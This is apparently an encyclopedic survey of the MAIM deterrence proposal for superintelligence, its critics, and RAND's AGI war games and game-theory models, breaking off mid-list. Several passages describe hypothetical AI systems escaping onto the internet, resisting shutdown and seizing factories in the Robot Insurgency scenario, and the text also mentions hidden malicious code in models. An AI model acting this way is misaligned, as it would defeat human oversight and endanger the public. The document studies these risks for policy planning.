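The authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want states to move from spying towards agreed verification, and from sabotage by one state towards off-switches shared by several. Hendrycks says that states might eventually allow the development of superintelligence if it were multilateral and everyone had a clear share in the benefits.

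### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors entirely, because deterrence works only on people with something to lose. The main measure is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and buyers would report each resale or move. More inspectors would visit datacentres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. The paper gives the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and then secretly sends them to China. Updates to the chips' built-in software could add a location check.

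They focus on chips because these are physical objects that few companies can make, and because computing power predicts a model's ability. They cite studies that found a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. But a group that steals a finished model doesn't have to train one, so they also want companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. They also want companies to add safeguards against misuse, much as companies that make DNA to order refuse requests for known pathogens.

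Hendrycks wants security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal staff, but thinks stopping superpowers is far harder and much less important. This fits MAIM, which relies on great powers being able to see into one another's projects. It fits less easily with what Schmidt wrote in January 2025, when, according to Fortune, he called for American investment in open-source AI to compete with DeepSeek. Anyone, including terrorists, can download an open model, so the two positions are compatible only if companies keep their most dangerous models closed.

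The competitiveness section of *Superintelligence Strategy* is more conventional. It recommends that the United States make more of its own drones and produce advanced chips at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. It also recommends easier immigration for AI scientists. *Superintelligence Strategy* would legally require AI agents to take reasonable care not to harm the public, to look after the interests of the people they act for, and not to lie. Hendrycks expects the United States and China to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones. MAIM is meant to prevent only a race for superintelligence.

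### How MAIM differs from MAD

Hendrycks says he chose the name largely as an allusion, and he and Khoja think critics have taken the comparison with nuclear weapons too literally. The two forms of deterrence have a similar structure but differ in almost every detail. In both, rivals are vulnerable to one another, a bid for supremacy brings a damaging response, and each side does better by holding back.

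| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to be deterred | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance, above all an intelligence recursion |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Cost to the offender | Destruction of the country | Loss of the AI project, and more if the conflict spreads |
| Warning | Missile launches are easy to detect | Outsiders may misjudge an AI's abilities, or miss a hidden project |
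| Need to identify the attacker | Essential, so that retaliation hits the right country | Unnecessary, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Uncertain, since the owner may rebuild or move the project |
| Risk from the technology itself | Weapons stay inert until someone launches them | An advanced AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Well established | Still largely missing |
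| Expected duration | Decades so far | Some years, until states agree on something more stable |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. They judge that MAIM clearly lacks an unmistakable redline, visible attacks, clear attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three uncertain: whether the ability to retaliate would survive an attack, whether the response would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology.

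Some of these count less against MAIM than others. Attribution and the survival of retaliatory forces matter when a state has to strike back after an attack, but under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's project before any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which didn't depend on Iran attacking anyone. The rest of the list applies in full, because a state can't stop a project it hasn't noticed and a threat that may not work is easier to ignore.

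*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in timing mathematically. In its nuclear case, a state compares waiting, which preserves the status quo, with striking first. Let *p* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, *D* the damage from nuclear war if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. The state gains by striking only if it values victory at more than *V\**, where

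*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

Suppose that *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, in any unit of value. If a first strike has a 90 percent chance of success, victory needs to be worth only about 122 to justify it. If the chance is 10 percent, victory must be worth 9,100, and the required value grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. In this model, hidden submarines deter a first strike by making *p*, its chance of success, very small.

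In a race to AGI, waiting no longer preserves the status quo. If the leader controls its AI, the other state is left with almost nothing, and if the leader loses control, both suffer the disaster. The loser has no credible second strike, because the winner would dominate in every field. MAIM is meant to restore the reason to wait by making a racing project unlikely to finish. If sabotage would stop nine projects out of ten, a racing state would spend just as much for a tenth of the chance of success.

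That leaves much less room for error than MAD does. A nuclear power that fails to see an attack coming can still retaliate from its submarines, but a state that overlooks a rival's recursion may be unable to respond later. Knowing this, each government would be tempted to sabotage early, on weak evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as a further vulnerability on top of MAD, so any government considering a strike on a rival's datacentre would still have to reckon with that rival's nuclear weapons.

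## Would threats of sabotage deter? The debate since 2025

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's first reply to the proposal, came out eight days after it was published. Wildeford and Delaney replied that spring, as did David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction. Jason Ross Arnold followed in August, and in September Hendrycks and Khoja answered all the critics in one essay. Most of the critics accepted that a state might fear a rival's superintelligence but doubted that threatening sabotage would prevent it, and some thought the threat would make war more likely.

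In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis sets out what deterrence normally needs. There must be a redline that a rival has to cross to get what it wants and that the deterring side can monitor and explain. That side must be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. His example is Taiwan, where an invasion would be unmistakable and might bring war with the United States. MAIM has to meet the same conditions for software that a company is developing in its own buildings.

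### Seeing how close a rival is

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that governments will often misjudge a rival's progress. Spies and satellites can track chips and datacentres, but better algorithms or new model designs may matter just as much and are much harder to see. DeepSeek built R1 with far less hardware than leading American models needed, and its release surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. An intelligence service would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a rival might spread false information to look slower than it was.

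Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage when Beijing was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Each side would know the other was tempted to attack early, which would give both a reason to strike first. More spying might not reassure either side, because the access a state needs to check on a project would also let it steal the project's methods.

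In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, Rehman similarly expects no physical evidence like that left by the first Soviet nuclear test when someone first deploys a superintelligence. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters after that test, and some senior American officials still refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over.

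Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They add that MAIM at least includes inspections, which the threat of sabotage would push states to accept. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the redline, but can get them only by threatening to punish a crossing it can't yet see. The state could instead threaten ordinary datacentres, or things unrelated to AI, but that would look much more like blackmail.

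Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival that fortifies its sites and rejects every demand for transparency has shown hostile intentions. But a state that only wanted to guard its secrets would do the same, so a refusal is weak evidence of a bid for dominance.

### Where the redline would lie

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the red line at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react. An AI that writes software by itself is an ordinary product, but many of them together might soon be designing a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

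A state could also approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI already speeds up AI research a little more with each new model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may have begun, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering, but nobody has treated this as grounds for sabotage.

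Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a ban on dangerous progress would block useful products too. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training by giving it better tools.

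Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections would let states agree on earlier redlines if a recursion turned out to be too fast to stop. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive, but no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. If talks fail, a state can use mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far.

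A vague threshold for retaliation is probably less harmful for attacks on power grids than for AI development. Nobody knows how much damage to a grid would bring a nuclear response, though a government knows whether it is attacking one. But AI companies move towards a recursion in their normal work, and their government may not realise that a rival considers the latest step a provocation.

### Whether a rival would attack, and whether it would work

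Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would feel desperate enough to attack, because it was only months behind and could probably steal the best American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could change that. They point out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written about turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed doing a decade of research in a year or a month. These statements give Beijing a reason to worry that a recursion might work, though they don't show that it would.

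China would also have to risk war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. If a vague nuclear threat has protected the American power grid, as in Hendrycks and Khoja's own example, a similar threat might protect American datacentres, and then MAIM would fail.

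Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined project, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to the last good version of a model. He says Stuxnet damaged about 11 percent of vulnerable centrifuges, lower than the fifth of Iran's centrifuges that Kissinger and his co-authors mention. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment, so an owner could probably contain an attack before it reached most of them. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept building AI, but more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample.

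Hendrycks and Khoja think the projects are much more fragile, partly because powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also expect attitudes to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Sabotage might also work without destroying anything. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its own AI for military planning, which would make its lead in AI worth much less.

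### What a sabotaged state would lose

RAND's main objection applies even if everyone believes the threat. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues write that halting AI development would have "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack. The state loses its programme either way, so it might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows what this objection turns on. Suppose that success is worth *G* to a state, sabotage costs it *K*, and halting is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, racing is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pK* on average. Racing therefore pays unless *p* is greater than

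*G* / (*G* + *K*)

With *G* = 100 and *K* = 10, sabotage has to succeed more than 91 percent of the time to make racing worse than halting. With *K* = 100, anything over 50 percent is enough. If being sabotaged leaves a state no worse off than halting, *K* is 0, and even a 99 percent chance of sabotage wouldn't deter it from racing.

RAND's objection is therefore strong if a sabotaged state loses only its AI project, but much weaker if it loses other things too. Abecassis describes this as a choice between denial and punishment. Denial makes the project likely to fail, which raises *p*. Punishment makes the state worse off even if the project succeeds, and in this simplified example a harsher attack raises *K*. He thinks sabotage can delay a project but not reliably deny it, so states would have to threaten attacks on things other than AI, and those threats are the most likely to start a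 war.

Rewards for stopping would help too. If an agreement made halting worth 40 instead of 0, the threshold with *K* = 10 would fall from 91 to about 55 percent. Getting the same result from punishment alone would require raising *K* to about 83. But the threshold rises if the other side keeps racing. If a rival's victory would cost the state 100 whether it halted or suffered sabotage, the threshold would be about 95 percent. A government that wants its rival to stop therefore has good reason to stop as well.

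The example assumes that governments care only about the average result. Many are more cautious, as Abecassis notes, and might refuse a gamble even when its average result is good. Fear of losing everything could also make them more reckless.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that MAIM can't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone. That claim is too strong, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium if each state expects sabotage to succeed often enough that it wouldn't gain by racing. But nobody knows how likely sabotage is to succeed, and each state must also believe that its rival would carry out the attack.

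Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Protecting a project from sabotage takes money and effort away from research, and a threat tied to recursion might push the state towards safer methods. They don't believe any state would continue whatever the consequences if it expected a strong response. Their first point is a retreat from the original hope, which was to prevent a race rather than slow it.

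### How much of this is the fault of MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues lend this some support, finding many of the same dangers in racing itself. Uncertainty about each other's AI could lead both sides into a war that each expected to win. A state might not know that hackers had already compromised its defences. Even an unfounded fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could make it quick to shoot in a crisis.

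The objections about visibility and sudden breakthroughs therefore apply to any race. MAIM could still make these problems worse, because governments that have prepared attacks and promised to use them may react faster to a false alarm. It could also reduce the problems if the threats led to inspections. The real disagreement between Arnold and his opponents is about which effect would be larger.

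Other objections apply only to MAIM. Because it relies on threats, its supporters have to show that sabotage would work and do enough damage to deter rivals. It also requires states to leave their projects open to attack, which an ordinary race does not.

RAND also objects to MAIM, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defence. Their argument works if the target is seeking dominance. But most AI development is commercial, and a government acting on poor intelligence could attack a project that threatened nobody.

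### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney estimated the odds that the whole argument holds, using the example of an American lead. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60 percent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then 60 percent likely that Washington would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent.

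These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them affect the estimate substantially. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. The estimate also counts only attacks that take place. Delaney recognises that the United States might decide not to race because it expected sabotage, the result MAIM's proponents want most, but he gives no separate figure for this.

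He treats whether MAIM would be good as a separate question. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how someone values a future shared with China compared with one that America dominates. A person who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of war to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war would not.

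Supporters of MAIM should want remote datacentres and security that foreign spies can still get through, while people who prefer an American lead should want fortified datacentres and a promise of severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both groups should support research on verification, which would make it possible to enforce an agreement if governments ever wanted one.

### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

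Mazarr, who co-wrote RAND's critique, offered an alternative in early 2026. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries will need testing, and factories will need time to make new products. If he is right, no country will suddenly be able to dominate the rest, and rivals will have no obvious moment to attack.

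Mazarr calls his plan Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would use new AI capabilities with restraint. Each would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and would gather better intelligence on the other's progress. Above all, each would disperse and protect its AI systems and prepare its society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and accidents involving AI. He thinks these dangers are more likely than a sudden bid for world domination.

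He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by replacing assured retaliation with a standing threat to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, and they want new defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington threaten sanctions and other penalties against any state that steals or sabotages American AI. All three proposals would make it harder for a rival to stop an American project, while MAIM would keep that possible.

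Mazarr's plan depends heavily on AI progressing gradually. He accepts that leaders might behave differently if they saw a single decisive threshold ahead. If recursive self-improvement gave one country years of progress in a few months, a promise not to interfere would protect the leading country and do little for the others. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily fortified race would invite panic.

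In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss promises of restraint without considering what a state could do to make them believable to rivals. They ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

They see two main obstacles to a credible promise of restraint. First, the rewards of dominance could be so large that a government might promise restraint, then break its word once nobody could stop it. Voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Second, leaders and their aims change, so Beijing might believe one president and still fear the next.

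Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that would be hard to reverse. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems' behavior. Delaney suggests that such an AI might also have to block attempts to build a successor that lacks the same rule, though he doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint. Nobody has shown that such a rule would hold, and a foreign government would need some way to verify that it was in place.

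But complete reassurance may not be necessary. China would not be sure that dominance was possible, that America was about to achieve it, or that America would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Patell and Guest argue that modest measures might keep China's fear below the level at which it would start a war. This is the best answer to the claim that states can't trust one another. It is less helpful in the case that most worries Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, in which an overwhelming American lead is obvious to everyone.

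### Sabotage as a step towards a halt

MIRI's researchers want threats against AI projects to support a ban. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in Time for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre from the air. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a looser arrangement called Threat of Sabotage, in which countries would keep AI progress slow by threatening one another's projects, much as under MAIM. Barnett and Scher think this would be stable only while countries could monitor and damage each other's projects, which might become harder if developers needed fewer chips.

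Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high, the same as for an American national project to build superintelligence first. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium rather than high, because development would be slower. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that deterrence, unlike a race, has the advantage of slowing both sides. If these judgements are right, MAIM would do little to prevent war, and its main benefit would be more time to make AI safe.

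Barnett and Scher do not think that is good enough. They want countries to build an international "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor AI development and stop it everywhere. Promises of non-aggression, or a share in AI's benefits, might help states move from threats to such an agreement. Abecassis would also draw the redline much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres. Other countries can see these more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and would have more time to respond. But the restrictions would also delay useful AI, and a government would have to threaten its rival over datacentres that were not yet dangerous.

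## Think tanks plan for AGI, 2023 to 2026

While Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to adopt one particular policy, researchers at several American think tanks prepared for AGI as military planners prepare for a war that may never come. In December 2023, RAND launched an initiative on how the US government should respond if AGI emerged. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, and Joel Predd, an electrical engineer there, write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that they don't know whether or when AGI will arrive, but they accept it as a "technically credible possibility". They fear that a government that dismissed the possibility would have no ideas ready when it needed them. Predd worked on most of RAND's main papers on AGI.

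Former officials ran some of these institutions and took part in their exercises, and a few wrote papers. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, led White House policy on technology and national security before he joined RAND in July 2022, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Jason Matheny*. Jeff Alstott, the founding director of the RAND centre that first housed the AGI initiative, worked for the National Security Council and the White House science office, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a conference biography. These staff posts ranked below Sullivan's. The experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, include Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense who was Schmidt's vice chair on the AI commission.

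### Five hard problems

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a list of five problems that AGI would create for national security. Mitre explained them to a Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model able to do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent in the field.

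One problem is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's networks that its owner could strike first and leave the enemy unable to retaliate with cyberattacks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, the contributors debate how an AGI race would affect peace. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, doubts that a similar first strike could work against nuclear weapons. He points out that a nuclear power could use decoys, move its forces at random and cut its launch systems off from outside networks, while the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. His objection doesn't apply to Mitre's example, which concerns only cyberattacks. But a country that could no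 longer retaliate online would still have its missiles, so the weapon might be much less decisive than it sounds.

AGI could also change the balance of power more gradually, which Mitre calls a systemic shift. It might favour armies that hide over armies that search, or large numbers of weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre cites research on earlier military inventions to argue that adopting a technology well usually matters more than discovering it. This conflicts with the fear of a wonder weapon, a single breakthrough that could decide a war, which would justify putting government money into research and secrecy. If adoption matters more, the government should spend on training, buying and reorganising, much as Milley and Schmidt recommended for drones.

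The third problem is that an AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" to people with little expertise, explaining each step of making a weapon such as a destructive computer virus. Mitre acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but thinks AI agents may start to help with the practical work too. Fearon considers this a bigger danger than war between great powers, because it could help individuals and small groups develop and use biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

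An AGI might also become an actor in its own right. Mitre uses the term "artificial entity" for a system that escapes onto the internet, pursues aims its designers never intended and resists attempts to turn it off. RAND ran an exercise about such a system.

The last problem, instability, is that the race itself could start a war before anyone has AGI. Mitre notes that what governments believe about a rival's progress could matter as much as the rival's actual progress. In the 2025 collection, Karl Mueller, who had co-written RAND's critique of MAIM, similarly argues that leaders' fear of a first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible.

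The contributors disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when each side has to guess what the other can do, so a quick and open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage answers that companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety, and he expected AI to handle most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors usually have reasons to hide their progress. A fast, secret race would combine the guessing that worries Kreps with the cut corners that worry Brundage.

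Mitre told another audience that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a crash programme to get a wonder weapon first would frighten rivals, and speeding up the adoption of powerful models across the economy would also put them within reach of more amateurs. The list is therefore more useful for finding what a policy has neglected than for choosing a policy.

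### Rehearsing the day after

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay of July 2025, Predd and his RAND colleague Matan Chorev argue for planning ahead (Chorev and Predd, 2025). They recall three presidents whose plans collapsed. George W. Bush intended to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions broke out across the Arab world, and Joe Biden wanted predictable relations with Russia so that he could concentrate on China. In each case, officials had seen many of the underlying trends but hadn't planned for the hardest form they might take. Chorev and Predd think AI could disrupt policy in the same way this decade, perhaps during the current presidential term.

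Chorev and Predd's argument is milder than their title. They want officials to prepare for severe outcomes even if they are optimistic about the technology, and to compare strategies with humility. Their examples show that surprises often overturn foreign policy. The examples are less helpful for deciding how much to spend on preparation, because they leave out the crises that officials prepared for but that never came.

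RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a crisis meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. Their designers doubt that the government can deal with AGI mainly through laws passed in advance, because its effects are so uncertain, and expect policy to develop through a series of emergencies. Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the advisers, with a RAND facilitator as the national security adviser. They hear about a crisis, argue over what to recommend, and then learn how it has developed. The exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and known weaknesses in computer systems are much as they are today.

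Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and utilities across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible at first. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are seizing factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

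The players' biggest difficulty was that the right response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they immediately needed China's help to lock down networks. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. A government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first hours might make the right policy impossible later.

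The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating datacentres that might be infected. They found they lacked most of the tools they wanted. They weren't sure the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and they thought it would need help from AI companies to analyse a hostile model quickly. Every group wanted backup systems for essential services and a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to counterattack, ranging from cutting off a single datacentre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought perhaps civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed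 to recover.

These findings are better evidence about gaps in preparation than about what a real cabinet would do. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four groups, and seven of those 17 went to people of the highest rank, including former deputy secretaries. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33, with junior analysts in 15 of them. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience. RAND also invited many of the officials because they worked on AI or had shown interest in it. And since RAND wrote the scenario, the exercise isn't evidence that AI agents are likely to behave this way. The complaint that officials couldn't shut down infected machines doesn't depend on the scenario, though, because human hackers could exploit the same weakness.

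A second scenario, Two Moonshots, concerns the race with China. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of it in *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They often favoured more investment, looser energy rules and giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Beyond that, their advice depended on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures and making a crisis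 with China more likely. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. How long they thought they had to respond depended on how they defined AGI. The players disagreed even though they all had the same facts, which suggests that an announcement of AGI would settle much less than forecasters tend to assume.

### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

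RAND researchers also studied the race with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful development and faster development that does less to reduce risk. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

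Accelerating while the rival stays careful pays off if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country still has a 25 percent chance of beating a reckless one. The left side is then 20, so the result depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 20. The table uses these invented numbers to show one country's average payoff in each case.

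| This country | Its rival | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Careful | 70 | 50 |
| Careful | Accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival is careful, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians devised at RAND in 1950. A promise to be careful wouldn't hold, because each side would gain by breaking it.

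When the shared cost is 30, a country does best by copying its rival, whether the rival is careful or races. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The countries can now keep to an agreement if each is confident enough of the other. With these numbers, a country should stay careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the shared cost rose to 100, a chance of one in five would be enough. An agreement therefore needs less trust when the danger is greater, but it still needs some, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

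The model may exaggerate the pressure to race. It assumes that a second racing project adds no danger, so a country whose rival is already racing has no safety reason to hold back. If the harm were instead 30 when one country races and 55 when both do, a country facing a racing rival would get 5 by racing and 10 by staying careful, and care would be the better choice in every case. Two racing projects probably are more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues mention that accounting for this would alter the game.

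They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. Let *p* be the chance that nobody builds AGI in a given round. In the meantime each country earns an ordinary return from its AI, which is *C* if both are careful and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If countries pick one speed and keep to it, mutual care is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

In the earlier example with a shared loss of 10, the middle term is 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn only about 1.1 more per round than racing. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more. So when the prize outweighs the shared risk, restraint becomes harder as AGI seems nearer. If racing also earns more in the meantime, restraint fails in this version even when AGI is far off. Countries could still threaten to permanently abandon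 careful development if a rival cheated, but that works only if they can detect cheating.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the United States and China a different choice, between cooperating and sabotaging each other. Philip Root appears to be the retired Army officer who, according to DARPA's *Philip Root*, became director of an office at the Pentagon research agency in 2022. In his first game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. He then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or an AI that pursues the wrong goals.

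Root and Abraham's team agree that the danger is shared but disagree about the effect of repeated rounds, which make matters worse in Root's model and can help in theirs. Root's result is also awkward for supporters of MAIM, because in his first game both countries end up resorting to sabotage when they fail to cooperate.

Neither model shows which game the United States and China are playing, because nobody has measured the gains and losses. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments judge these in the same way. The players in Two Moonshots, all advising one imaginary president, couldn't agree on how dangerous AGI was, so Washington and Beijing may well disagree more. If one government thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and the other a coordination game, the first will race and the second will have to follow.

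### Comparing strategies

Other RAND researchers compared complete national strategies, since a choice between fast and slow leaves out most of what governments do. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) say the government has paid too little attention to such strategies. They think the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 was about staying ahead in the technology, and that the country also needs to prepare for an industrial revolution. They expect national power to depend on thousands of uses of AI in businesses, schools, armies and government offices, and think this may take longer than enthusiasts claim. They describe six archetypal strategies, simplified so that planners can compare them, and recommend steps they think the country wouldn't regret under any of the six.

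The "Rideout" strategy of April 2026 has the narrower aim of making the American AI industry able to survive an attack and still respond, which is what riding out an attack means in nuclear planning. Frelinger and Mueller don't try to win the race or slow it down. They worry about the widespread expectation that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, which could lead to a disaster whether or not it is true. In the 2025 collection, Mueller had divided the ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects into making them fail, threatening to retaliate and rewarding restraint. Retaliation is difficult when the victim can't prove who sabotaged it. Rideout relies mainly on making attacks fail, which doesn't require identifying the attacker.

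In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and three colleagues (2026) look for goals that people with opposing views could accept. They argue that humanity needs a society in which people keep meaningful control of their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to have the chance to build that society. Few people would object to either goal, but both are very general. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who wants to build it first could agree to both and still recommend opposite policies.

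RAND's fullest attempt came in September 2026 with a strategy named "Freedom of Action". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter. As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, explains, its authors think nobody yet knows which policy is best, so the United States should spend money now to keep several available. They identify five uncertainties:

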